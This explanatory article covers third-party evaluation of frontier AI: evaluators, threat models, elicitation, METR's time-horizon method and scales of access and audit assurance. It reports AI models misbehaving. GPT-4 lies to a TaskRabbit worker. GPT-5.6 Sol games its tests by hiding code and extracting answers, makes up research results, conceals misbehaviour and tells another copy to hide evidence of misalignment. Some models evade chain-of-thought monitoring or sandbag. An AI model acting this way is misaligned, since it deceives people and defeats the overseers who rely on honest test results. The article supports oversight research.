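# Third-party evaluators of frontier AI: their role, their independence and the threat models they cover

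## What third-party evaluators are and what they are for

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its most capable models for risks of severe harm, or check its claims about the models' safety. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The risks are that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or might act on its own against the wishes of the people running it. There are few evaluators, and they include nonprofits, companies and government institutes. Most of their work on unreleased models happens at the developer's invitation.

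*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using outside evaluators. A developer's staff may fail to see the risks of a system they built themselves, especially in a close-knit team where nobody likes to voice doubts. And a company racing to release a model has a motive to find it safe enough, which puts pressure on its safety team to narrow the tests or sign off early. An outside evaluation means that someone without a product to release has examined the system, but it doesn't eliminate either problem, and an evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill also has a motive to find the model safe.

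### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of capability benchmarks. A model can therefore be at the frontier when an evaluator tests it and well behind eighteen months later, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

An evaluation, in the widest sense, is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Most evaluations of frontier models are narrower and consist of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a way of scoring the results. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model's capabilities and propensities can differ, since it might be able to copy itself to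 another server but never do so unprompted, or might try often and fail. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

A useful test is based on a threat model, a stated account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, with which capabilities and against which defences. One threat model for biological weapons involves a person with some training in biology who can buy the equipment but keeps failing at the laboratory steps. This person asks an AI model for help and has to get past the developer's safeguards (refusals, classifiers that screen requests, monitoring). An evaluator can infer from this that the test should cover laboratory troubleshooting, and that a quiz on pathogens would mostly measure textbook microbiology. The laboratory test would be much less useful if the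 attacker were a state programme with its own virologists.

Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the model, typically a customer deciding whether to buy it, does the testing. In a third-party assessment, the tester is neither the developer nor a user. In AI, the line between first-party and third-party assessment is blurry because developers also hire outside specialists to help with internal tests, which is close to first-party work.

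Red-teaming differs from evaluation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In red-teaming, experts try whatever they can think of to get past a model's safeguards or provoke harmful behaviour, and the outcome depends heavily on their skill. Critics compared the two in 2024. By their rough figures, an outside red-teaming exercise generally involved several specialists spending about ten hours each with a model, whereas an evaluation team used test suites that had taken it some 10,000 hours to develop. A gifted red-teamer may find in an afternoon a problem that no fixed suite tests for, but a suite produces scores that the evaluator can compare across models.

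An audit is a check against a standard. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so an auditor examines the company as well as the model. For frontier developers, their definition also includes deep access to non-public information. When they surveyed the field in January 2026, they found that outside evaluators still mainly measured models and rarely confirmed particular claims, partly because developers had seldom made claims specific enough to confirm.

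The public usually learns the results of third-party evaluations from a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

### The pilots of 2023

Work of this kind on frontier models began in early 2023, when ARC Evals, then a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, evaluated GPT-4 and Claude. Its threat model was that a model might, without a malicious person directing it, gather money and computing power, copy itself and escape the control of the people responsible for it. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI treated this as one form of power-seeking and wrote that ARC had assessed the model's ability to replicate autonomously and acquire resources. Later that year, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the team named these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", where adaptation means coping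 with new obstacles in the wild.

In a famous episode from the GPT-4 tests, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Overall, however, ARC found in preliminary experiments that the versions of GPT-4 it tried were ineffective at replicating on their own.

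ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation, and on 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, as it became an independent nonprofit. METR said that it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, correcting some people who by then thought it was an auditor of the developers. Its work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had done all the work under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the developers. No one had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release.

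The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. For GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks being tested), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded in the system card that a reliable judgement would need tests on the final model, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning.

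The pilots were real tests by an outside evaluator, but in March 2023 the public could rely on them only as much as they trusted OpenAI's account of them.

The access then seemed to stop. Critics complained in 2024 that METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and that developers hardly used outside evaluators before release. The only recent public example they found was Google DeepMind sharing a model with the British government's institute, and they considered that sharing minimal. They later corrected themselves because they had overlooked some outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. METR's own list of model evaluations is consistent with the complaint, with no entries between GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024.

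According to one second-hand account, an employee of a developer argued that outside evaluators were very slow and that the developer's own staff were far better at eliciting a model's capabilities. That may well have been true, and it is a decent reason not to expect better measurements from outsiders, but it does not remove the developer's conflict of interest.

In late 2026, by contrast, METR lists fifteen model evaluations, the latest of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer.

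The developers' standing policies are weaker than this suggests. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for working with third parties "when available and feasible". Any of the three could stop using external evaluators at any time without breaching this wording.

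### What outsiders are supposed to add

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, named three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own tests. The assessor may re-run them with the same prompts and scoring, which is most worthwhile when a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold, or may review the method. For example, cybersecurity tests are often "capture the flag" games, in which the player hunts for a hidden piece of text, and a reviewer would ask whether success shows real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. The broadest form of confirmation covers all the reasoning from test results to the decision to release. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual faults to look for, such as circular arguments or treating a lack of evidence for danger as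 evidence of safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level, are work of this kind. A reviewer who sees only documents learns how the developer intended its tests and safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

In a robustness assessment, the outside evaluator uses its own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. METR uses its own suites of tasks to measure how well models can do AI research autonomously. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not give it. Red-teaming is also a form of robustness assessment. When independent teams reach similar conclusions by different methods, the evidence is stronger than if the same test had been run twice. When they disagree, the developer learns something it could not have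 learnt from its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that outside methods vary in quality, that few people understand both elicitation and a field such as biology, and that even expert attackers can miss a vulnerability that the public finds after release.

The simplest function is supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist may notice a dangerous use that an AI researcher would miss. Some subjects are classified, and the developer may lack both the data and the people to test them. This help is valuable, but the outsider is designing tests for the developer to use, not judging the developer's claims. A mention of outside experts in a system card may refer to this kind of help rather than to an independent assessment.

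An evaluator could perform all of these functions without anyone outside the developer learning the result. The list should therefore also include public accountability, which the Forum's report omits. This means giving the people who bear the risk some evidence to judge it by. METR describes its purpose in roughly these terms, as publishing research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. Accountability depends on the right to publish, which the 2023 pilots lacked. Private confirmation can still make a model safer, because the developer may fix what the evaluator finds, but outsiders then have only the developer's word for what the evaluator concluded.

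Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods, and that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party testing without naming the testers. The contracts are private, so readers usually cannot tell whether the evaluator was free to object. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely control what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what is made public. They also argue that third-party evaluation has developed around these companies and catastrophic risks, and has neglected the businesses that deploy AI and the people it affects day to day.

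There is still a case for some secrecy. A full account of how a model helped someone make a weapon would help others make one, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. The right to publish therefore needs a rule for redacting confidential passages before publication, and who applies that rule probably matters about as much as the right itself.

### Who does the work

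The table lists organisations that evaluate frontier models or develop the methods for doing so.

| Organisation | Type | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Loss of control over AI agents: what they can do alone, and whether monitoring would catch them |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit (as of January 2026) | Scheming and deception |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tools and methods for examining model behaviour |
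| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Monitoring and containing AI agents that may misbehave |
| AVERI | Nonprofit think tank | How to make auditing of developers work |
| Irregular | Company | Cybersecurity |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Company | General evaluation services |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government institute | Severe risks across several fields, including testing before release |
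| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government institute | Testing before release, and measurement standards |

These organisations differ greatly in size. Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart has far less. Among private evaluators, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, a large sum for a nonprofit in this field.

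Third-party evaluators also differ in what they do. AVERI's co-founder Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it exists to work out how auditing could become effective and universal, so it shouldn't be counted among the teams that test models. Accenture, a large consultancy, is also new to the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with it on a full-service evaluation practice after committing to embedded evaluators. Several smaller organisations, among them FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, specialise in attacking safeguards.

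Governments have begun to pool their methods too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It started in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since refocused on the science of measurement.

Most private evaluators cover only one or two kinds of risk. A developer that wants independent evidence on biology, hacking and loss of control will usually have to work with at least three of them, or with a government institute that covers several fields.

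## How an outside evaluation is carried out

An outside evaluation begins with a threat model. The evaluator decides which ability the threat would require, finds tasks that represent it, gets the model to perform as well as it can on them, and interprets the scores. The evaluator then writes a conclusion, which the developer should ideally have before it releases the model. METR followed these steps in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The scoring went wrong and METR said so, which makes the case unusually easy to learn from.

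### From a threat to a set of tasks

Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three threat models METR used in that evaluation in August 2025: automated AI research, rogue replication and strategic sabotage. Automated AI research matters most for the Sol case. The worry is that a model able to do a developer's research would help build a better model, which would do the research faster still, until capabilities grew faster than anyone could build safeguards. To do this, a model would have to complete long technical projects with little human help, so that is the ability to look for.

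The evaluator usually chooses what to measure, and no later step can correct a bad choice. If the danger lies elsewhere, even a very accurate measurement of a model's programming ability won't reveal it.

Evaluators can't test a model by giving it a whole research laboratory to run. METR has mainly used software tasks instead, since much of AI research is programming and a computer can check most of the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells them to define precisely in advance the ability they want to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct", and to justify their choice of tasks. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. Hidden tests can check whether a program works, but not whether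 the experiment was worth running.

Some critics think this flaw is serious. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour clearly defined work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's measurements suggest. METR has partly addressed this objection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

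Naam's objection weakens forecasts built on METR's results more than it weakens METR's conclusions that a particular model is not yet dangerous. If a model fails at a tidy, well-specified version of a job, it will probably fail at the messy version too, so tidy tasks are fairly good for ruling a danger out but much worse for showing that one has arrived.

### Thresholds and elicitation

A test score is hard to use until someone has decided what score would be worrying. Developers set most of these thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and METR gave an opinion on whether Sol had reached it. These policies describe thresholds in words, so the evaluator has to judge which test results would meet them. An evaluator who makes that judgement after seeing the scores can let almost any model pass. The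 International Network therefore recommends preregistration, in which the evaluator writes and approves the experiments and a draft report before starting work with the model.

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the model's scores to assess threats in three stages. It checked whether the model fitted the historical trend in capabilities, extended the trend forward, and compared the predicted capabilities with its threat models. This forecast gives the developer some warning about its next models, but only if the trend holds.

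The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full ability. A model needs a harness, the software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again, and a poor harness can make it seem much less capable than it is. METR ran Sol in its own ReAct harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness (METR, 2026). It provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals) and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

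Elicitation can also push a score too high. An evaluator who keeps rewriting the prompt until the model gets the test questions right has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five items for experimenting by hand, about 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

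More often, though, evaluators worry that a score is too low. A success shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may have refused, misread the instructions or used up its computing budget. The company serving it may have supplied a degraded version, perhaps one compressed to save money. Evaluators can sometimes detect this by comparing early results with the developer's own scores. The model might even have deliberately underperformed because it recognised the test.

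Chance also affects the results. If a model succeeds at a task once in twenty attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. An evaluator who stops there will record that it cannot do the task. Someone who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one success, so the evaluator's result is falsely reassuring if that person can tell a success from a failure.

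An evaluator can't rule out all of these explanations from outside. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against badly underestimating the model relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. The developer therefore has some influence over the result even when the evaluator chooses every task and does all the scoring.

### Human baselines and the time horizon

A raw score such as 60% is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how hard the tasks were. METR therefore measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model itself can keep running. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes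 to finish a task that takes a skilled person four hours.

METR gets the horizon by fitting a curve to all the runs. If a person needs time t for a task and the model's horizon is h, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly one half. With a β of 0.6, a figure picked only for illustration, the model would succeed at 77% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and at 23% of tasks four times as long. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Neither percentage has any special connection with harm. A criminal who can try again and again may be content with a model that succeeds one time in ten, whereas someone who leaves a model to run a laboratory overnight needs it to be far more reliable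 than 80%.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the curve can be placed well only if the model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. Once the model solves most of the hardest tasks, too few are left to show where its ability ends. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had enlarged its task set only a month before. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This is still a small number on which to base a claim about the strongest models. Longer tasks would help, but timing a month-long task properly means paying somebody for a month, so evaluators may have to estimate the human time for tasks of that length.

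### One set of runs, three scores

METR tried to measure Sol on this enlarged set of tasks and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden there to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted concealed source code that stated the expected answer.

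METR then had to decide what to do with these runs, and the horizon changed enormously with the decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. If the cheating attempts count as failures, Sol does badly on many long tasks and the curve drops below 50% at around 11 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If they count as successes, Sol passes so many long tasks that the curve crosses 50% far beyond the range METR trusts its tasks to measure, so the result of over 270 hours, nearly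 seven working weeks, is an extrapolation. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Each treatment assumes something about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. If METR caught all the cheating, the right figure for honest work should lie between the two results, leaving aside the noise in both. If METR missed some, it counted those runs as successes under every treatment, and even 11.3 hours may be too high.

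METR's standard rule is the more sensible one for judging whether Sol can do long research projects, though it could not make the measurement reliable. Finding a flaw in a test environment and using it to read hidden code takes a different skill from the one being tested. There is still a case for giving the model some credit, because an evaluator whose threat model concerned hacking, or an AI agent breaking out of its restrictions, would want to know about that skill.

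METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The problem also appeared outside METR's tasks. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results.

### What METR still concluded

METR had no usable horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it inferred that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

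This conclusion is probably right, but it rests on less independent evidence than one might expect from an outside evaluation. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and the appeal to the trend is somewhat circular, because one purpose of measuring a new model is to find out whether it has broken the trend. The argument still holds because the threshold is far away. Fully automated research is a very demanding standard, and a model could be well ahead of its rivals without meeting it. METR would not have had a good answer if OpenAI had asked whether Sol was twice as capable as its predecessor.

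### Capabilities and propensities

In Sol's case a propensity, the tendency to cheat, spoiled a capability evaluation. Evaluators push a model as hard as they can to measure a capability, but they have to avoid pushing it when they measure a propensity. If a model lies after being told to win at any cost, evaluators learn little about how it ordinarily behaves.

A propensity evaluation needs many situations that resemble real use. A few hundred test runs would most likely miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, yet a model in wide use could show that behaviour many times a day. METR believes that even the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate may be different outside these tests.

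METR concentrated on capabilities because it considers them the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. It also noted some bad tendencies, both in its own runs and in incidents OpenAI reported to it. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment (aims or conduct at odds with what its developer intended).

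METR found it reassuring that the cheating had been discovered. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its chain of thought look clean, had monitored internal use extensively and had shared what it found. METR reasoned that if these practices revealed cheating, they would probably also have revealed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might worry more about a future model with a much better record, since that model might have learnt to evade detection.

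The argument has some force, but it extrapolates from misbehaviour that was easy to see to misbehaviour that a more careful model would try to hide. A monitor that catches the first kind may well miss the second. METR itself says that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

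### The handover, and the contrast with Claude Opus 5.5

Evaluators try to report before release so that the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release, but the decision remains with the developer. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it.

Evaluators can also have little time. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic in September 2026, it had ten business days to test the model through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a model. METR (2026) called the five-task evaluation preliminary. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, which is closer to the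 kind of judgement that software tasks don't test.

METR also asked different questions about Opus 5.5 than about Sol. It assessed whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. For Sol, METR had given a view on a named threshold and commented on the model's conduct.

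The question about the period of development concerns a company's rate of progress, which testing through an API cannot measure directly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination". This is modest support, because test results can be consistent with a claim even when the tests had little chance of disproving it.

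Six weeks later METR published a study based on internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. This doesn't strictly contradict the system card, since the later study covered unreleased models and AI accounted for only part of the speed-up. But the study, which required Anthropic's records, came much closer to answering the question.

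The two pre-release evaluations also differed in who controlled the text. METR wrote its own post about Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and said it had changed no conclusions as a result, although OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version, which Anthropic printed in its system card. METR accepts no payment for such work, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

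Anthropic concedes that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

### What evaluators should disclose

Sol's three horizons show why readers need more than the final number. If METR had followed its standard rule and published only "11.3 hours", the result would have been correct by its own method, but almost no outsider could have known how fragile the figure was.

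The International Network asks evaluators to report the purpose of an evaluation and to define what they measured and what they left out. They should document the version of the model, who served it, the prompts, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts, and say whether the safeguards were on. They should also record the settings they tried and abandoned, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether the final set-up gave the model a fair test. They should include a measure of uncertainty with their results. If another AI model scored the results, evaluators should check a sample of its scores against human ones. They should also report any signs in the transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested.

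The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the runs, since averages can hide both cheating and simple faults. It recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, and using AI scanners when there are too many to read. These recommendations don't require an evaluator to publish the logs, and for dangerous subjects it often shouldn't. But a second evaluator with access to the logs could at least check how the first classified doubtful cases.

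The Network wrote these recommendations for automated tests of models that answer questions. They exclude evaluations of AI agents, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, although the Network says that many of the practices carry over to agents. METR's work on Sol falls largely within the excluded areas. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also covers interpretation. It asks developers to explain in their model reports how each test relates to a threat model and how the results led to their conclusions about risk.

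By these standards, METR's summary of the Sol evaluation explains its scoring well. It defines cheating, gives examples and sets out all three estimates. But it doesn't include the cheating rate or the benchmark scores from OpenAI that helped METR reach its conclusion, so readers can follow the reasoning without being able to check that part of the evidence.

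## What evaluators are allowed to see

If METR had had only the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have run the same tasks but would have learnt less from them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, access to information about it, and time. A developer can give evaluators plenty of one and little of the others.

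### Access to the model

An evaluator without special access has to test the public product. The product's refusals and filters hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Any warning from the evaluator also comes after release. Such a test can still show what an ordinary user could get from the product.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers but can't look inside the model. The developer may also let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, test checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or use a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests; all of this still counts as black-box access. Evaluators use the helpful-only version to estimate how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed, and the ordinary version to test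 how well the safeguards hold.

Black-box access also includes the raw chain of thought. It helps an evaluator tell a refusal from a real inability, and it may show that a model deceived someone on purpose. But it isn't a complete record of what the model does. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, concludes from Google's safety documents that Argon's chain of thought is readable by default, but that the model can often evade monitoring of it when motivated to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

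Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to produce each word. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing it, but log-probabilities would show the figure in a single run. This helps much less with long tasks, because a model can complete them in too many different ways for an evaluator to add up the probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

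White-box access covers the whole model. The evaluator can read and change its activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and can train it towards any goal. The evaluator can therefore look for signs that a model internally represents a statement as a lie, even if the statement sounds honest. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) described most outside assessments as black-box.

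### Information and time

Evaluators can't learn everything they need to know by prompting the model. If they know which subjects the developer filtered out of the training data, they can guess which dangerous abilities the model may have learnt and test for those. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the list of tools in the product help them judge whether a test resembles real use. Internal results let them check the developer's claims, for instance whether a reassuring score came from a version with the safeguards switched on.

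Sometimes a developer offers only an assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Evaluators need access to a company's staff to check claims about the company itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview people in safety, security, policy and product, because a company may have an excellent release checklist that its staff don't follow.

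The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mostly find obvious problems. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, in which case the evaluator spends a month on a version that never ships.

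One kind of access can partly make up for the lack of another. For example, an evaluator who is short of time can use log-probabilities to get precise estimates from fewer runs. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by prompting, even with access to the entire training set. Full internal reports are also of little use if the evaluator has only five days to read them.

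### A scale for access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Topics in and missing from the training data; intended behaviour; system prompt and tools; the developer's assertions about its own tests; list, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low risk |
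| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, classifier responses | How the model connects to tools and data; settings used in the product; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes affect the output), training towards a custom goal, the classifiers themselves | Contents of datasets; design of the software around the model; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

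Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". The Code's text is vague, and the matching is their own interpretation. They relied on public information, so they may have missed cases where evaluators had better access. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers because existing technical and legal safeguards could handle most of the remaining security risk.

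The time allowed for an evaluation is nearly the same at every level of the scale, but the time evaluators get in practice varies a great deal. METR had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, which falls short of AL1 however good the rest of its access was. A developer that says it gave an evaluator "AL2 access" should therefore also say how long the evaluator had.

### A scale for confidence

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues measure how much confidence an audit justifies. More access usually allows more confidence, but a white-box study of one model would still leave an auditor ignorant of the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake, in which someone takes a part for the whole, an abstraction error. A company might have a well-defended public product, for instance, and store its model weights carelessly. (Weights are the learnt numbers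 that make up a model, so whoever steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards.)

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, chain of thought, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company states, including that its practice matches its documents and that it has no undisclosed systems |
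| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety cases, interviews across departments | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | That the monitoring works, that nobody has compromised the hardware supply, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
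| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, or an unknown way to break well-studied encryption |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor would need at least AAL-3 to say that the company had no undisclosed large training runs.

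Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations of extreme distrust, such as verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

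The column on trust is probably the most useful part for an outside reader. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may catch honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against a company that sets out to deceive. A clean AAL-1 report is therefore reassuring mainly when the reader already trusts the company to be honest.

### Evidence that access changes the findings

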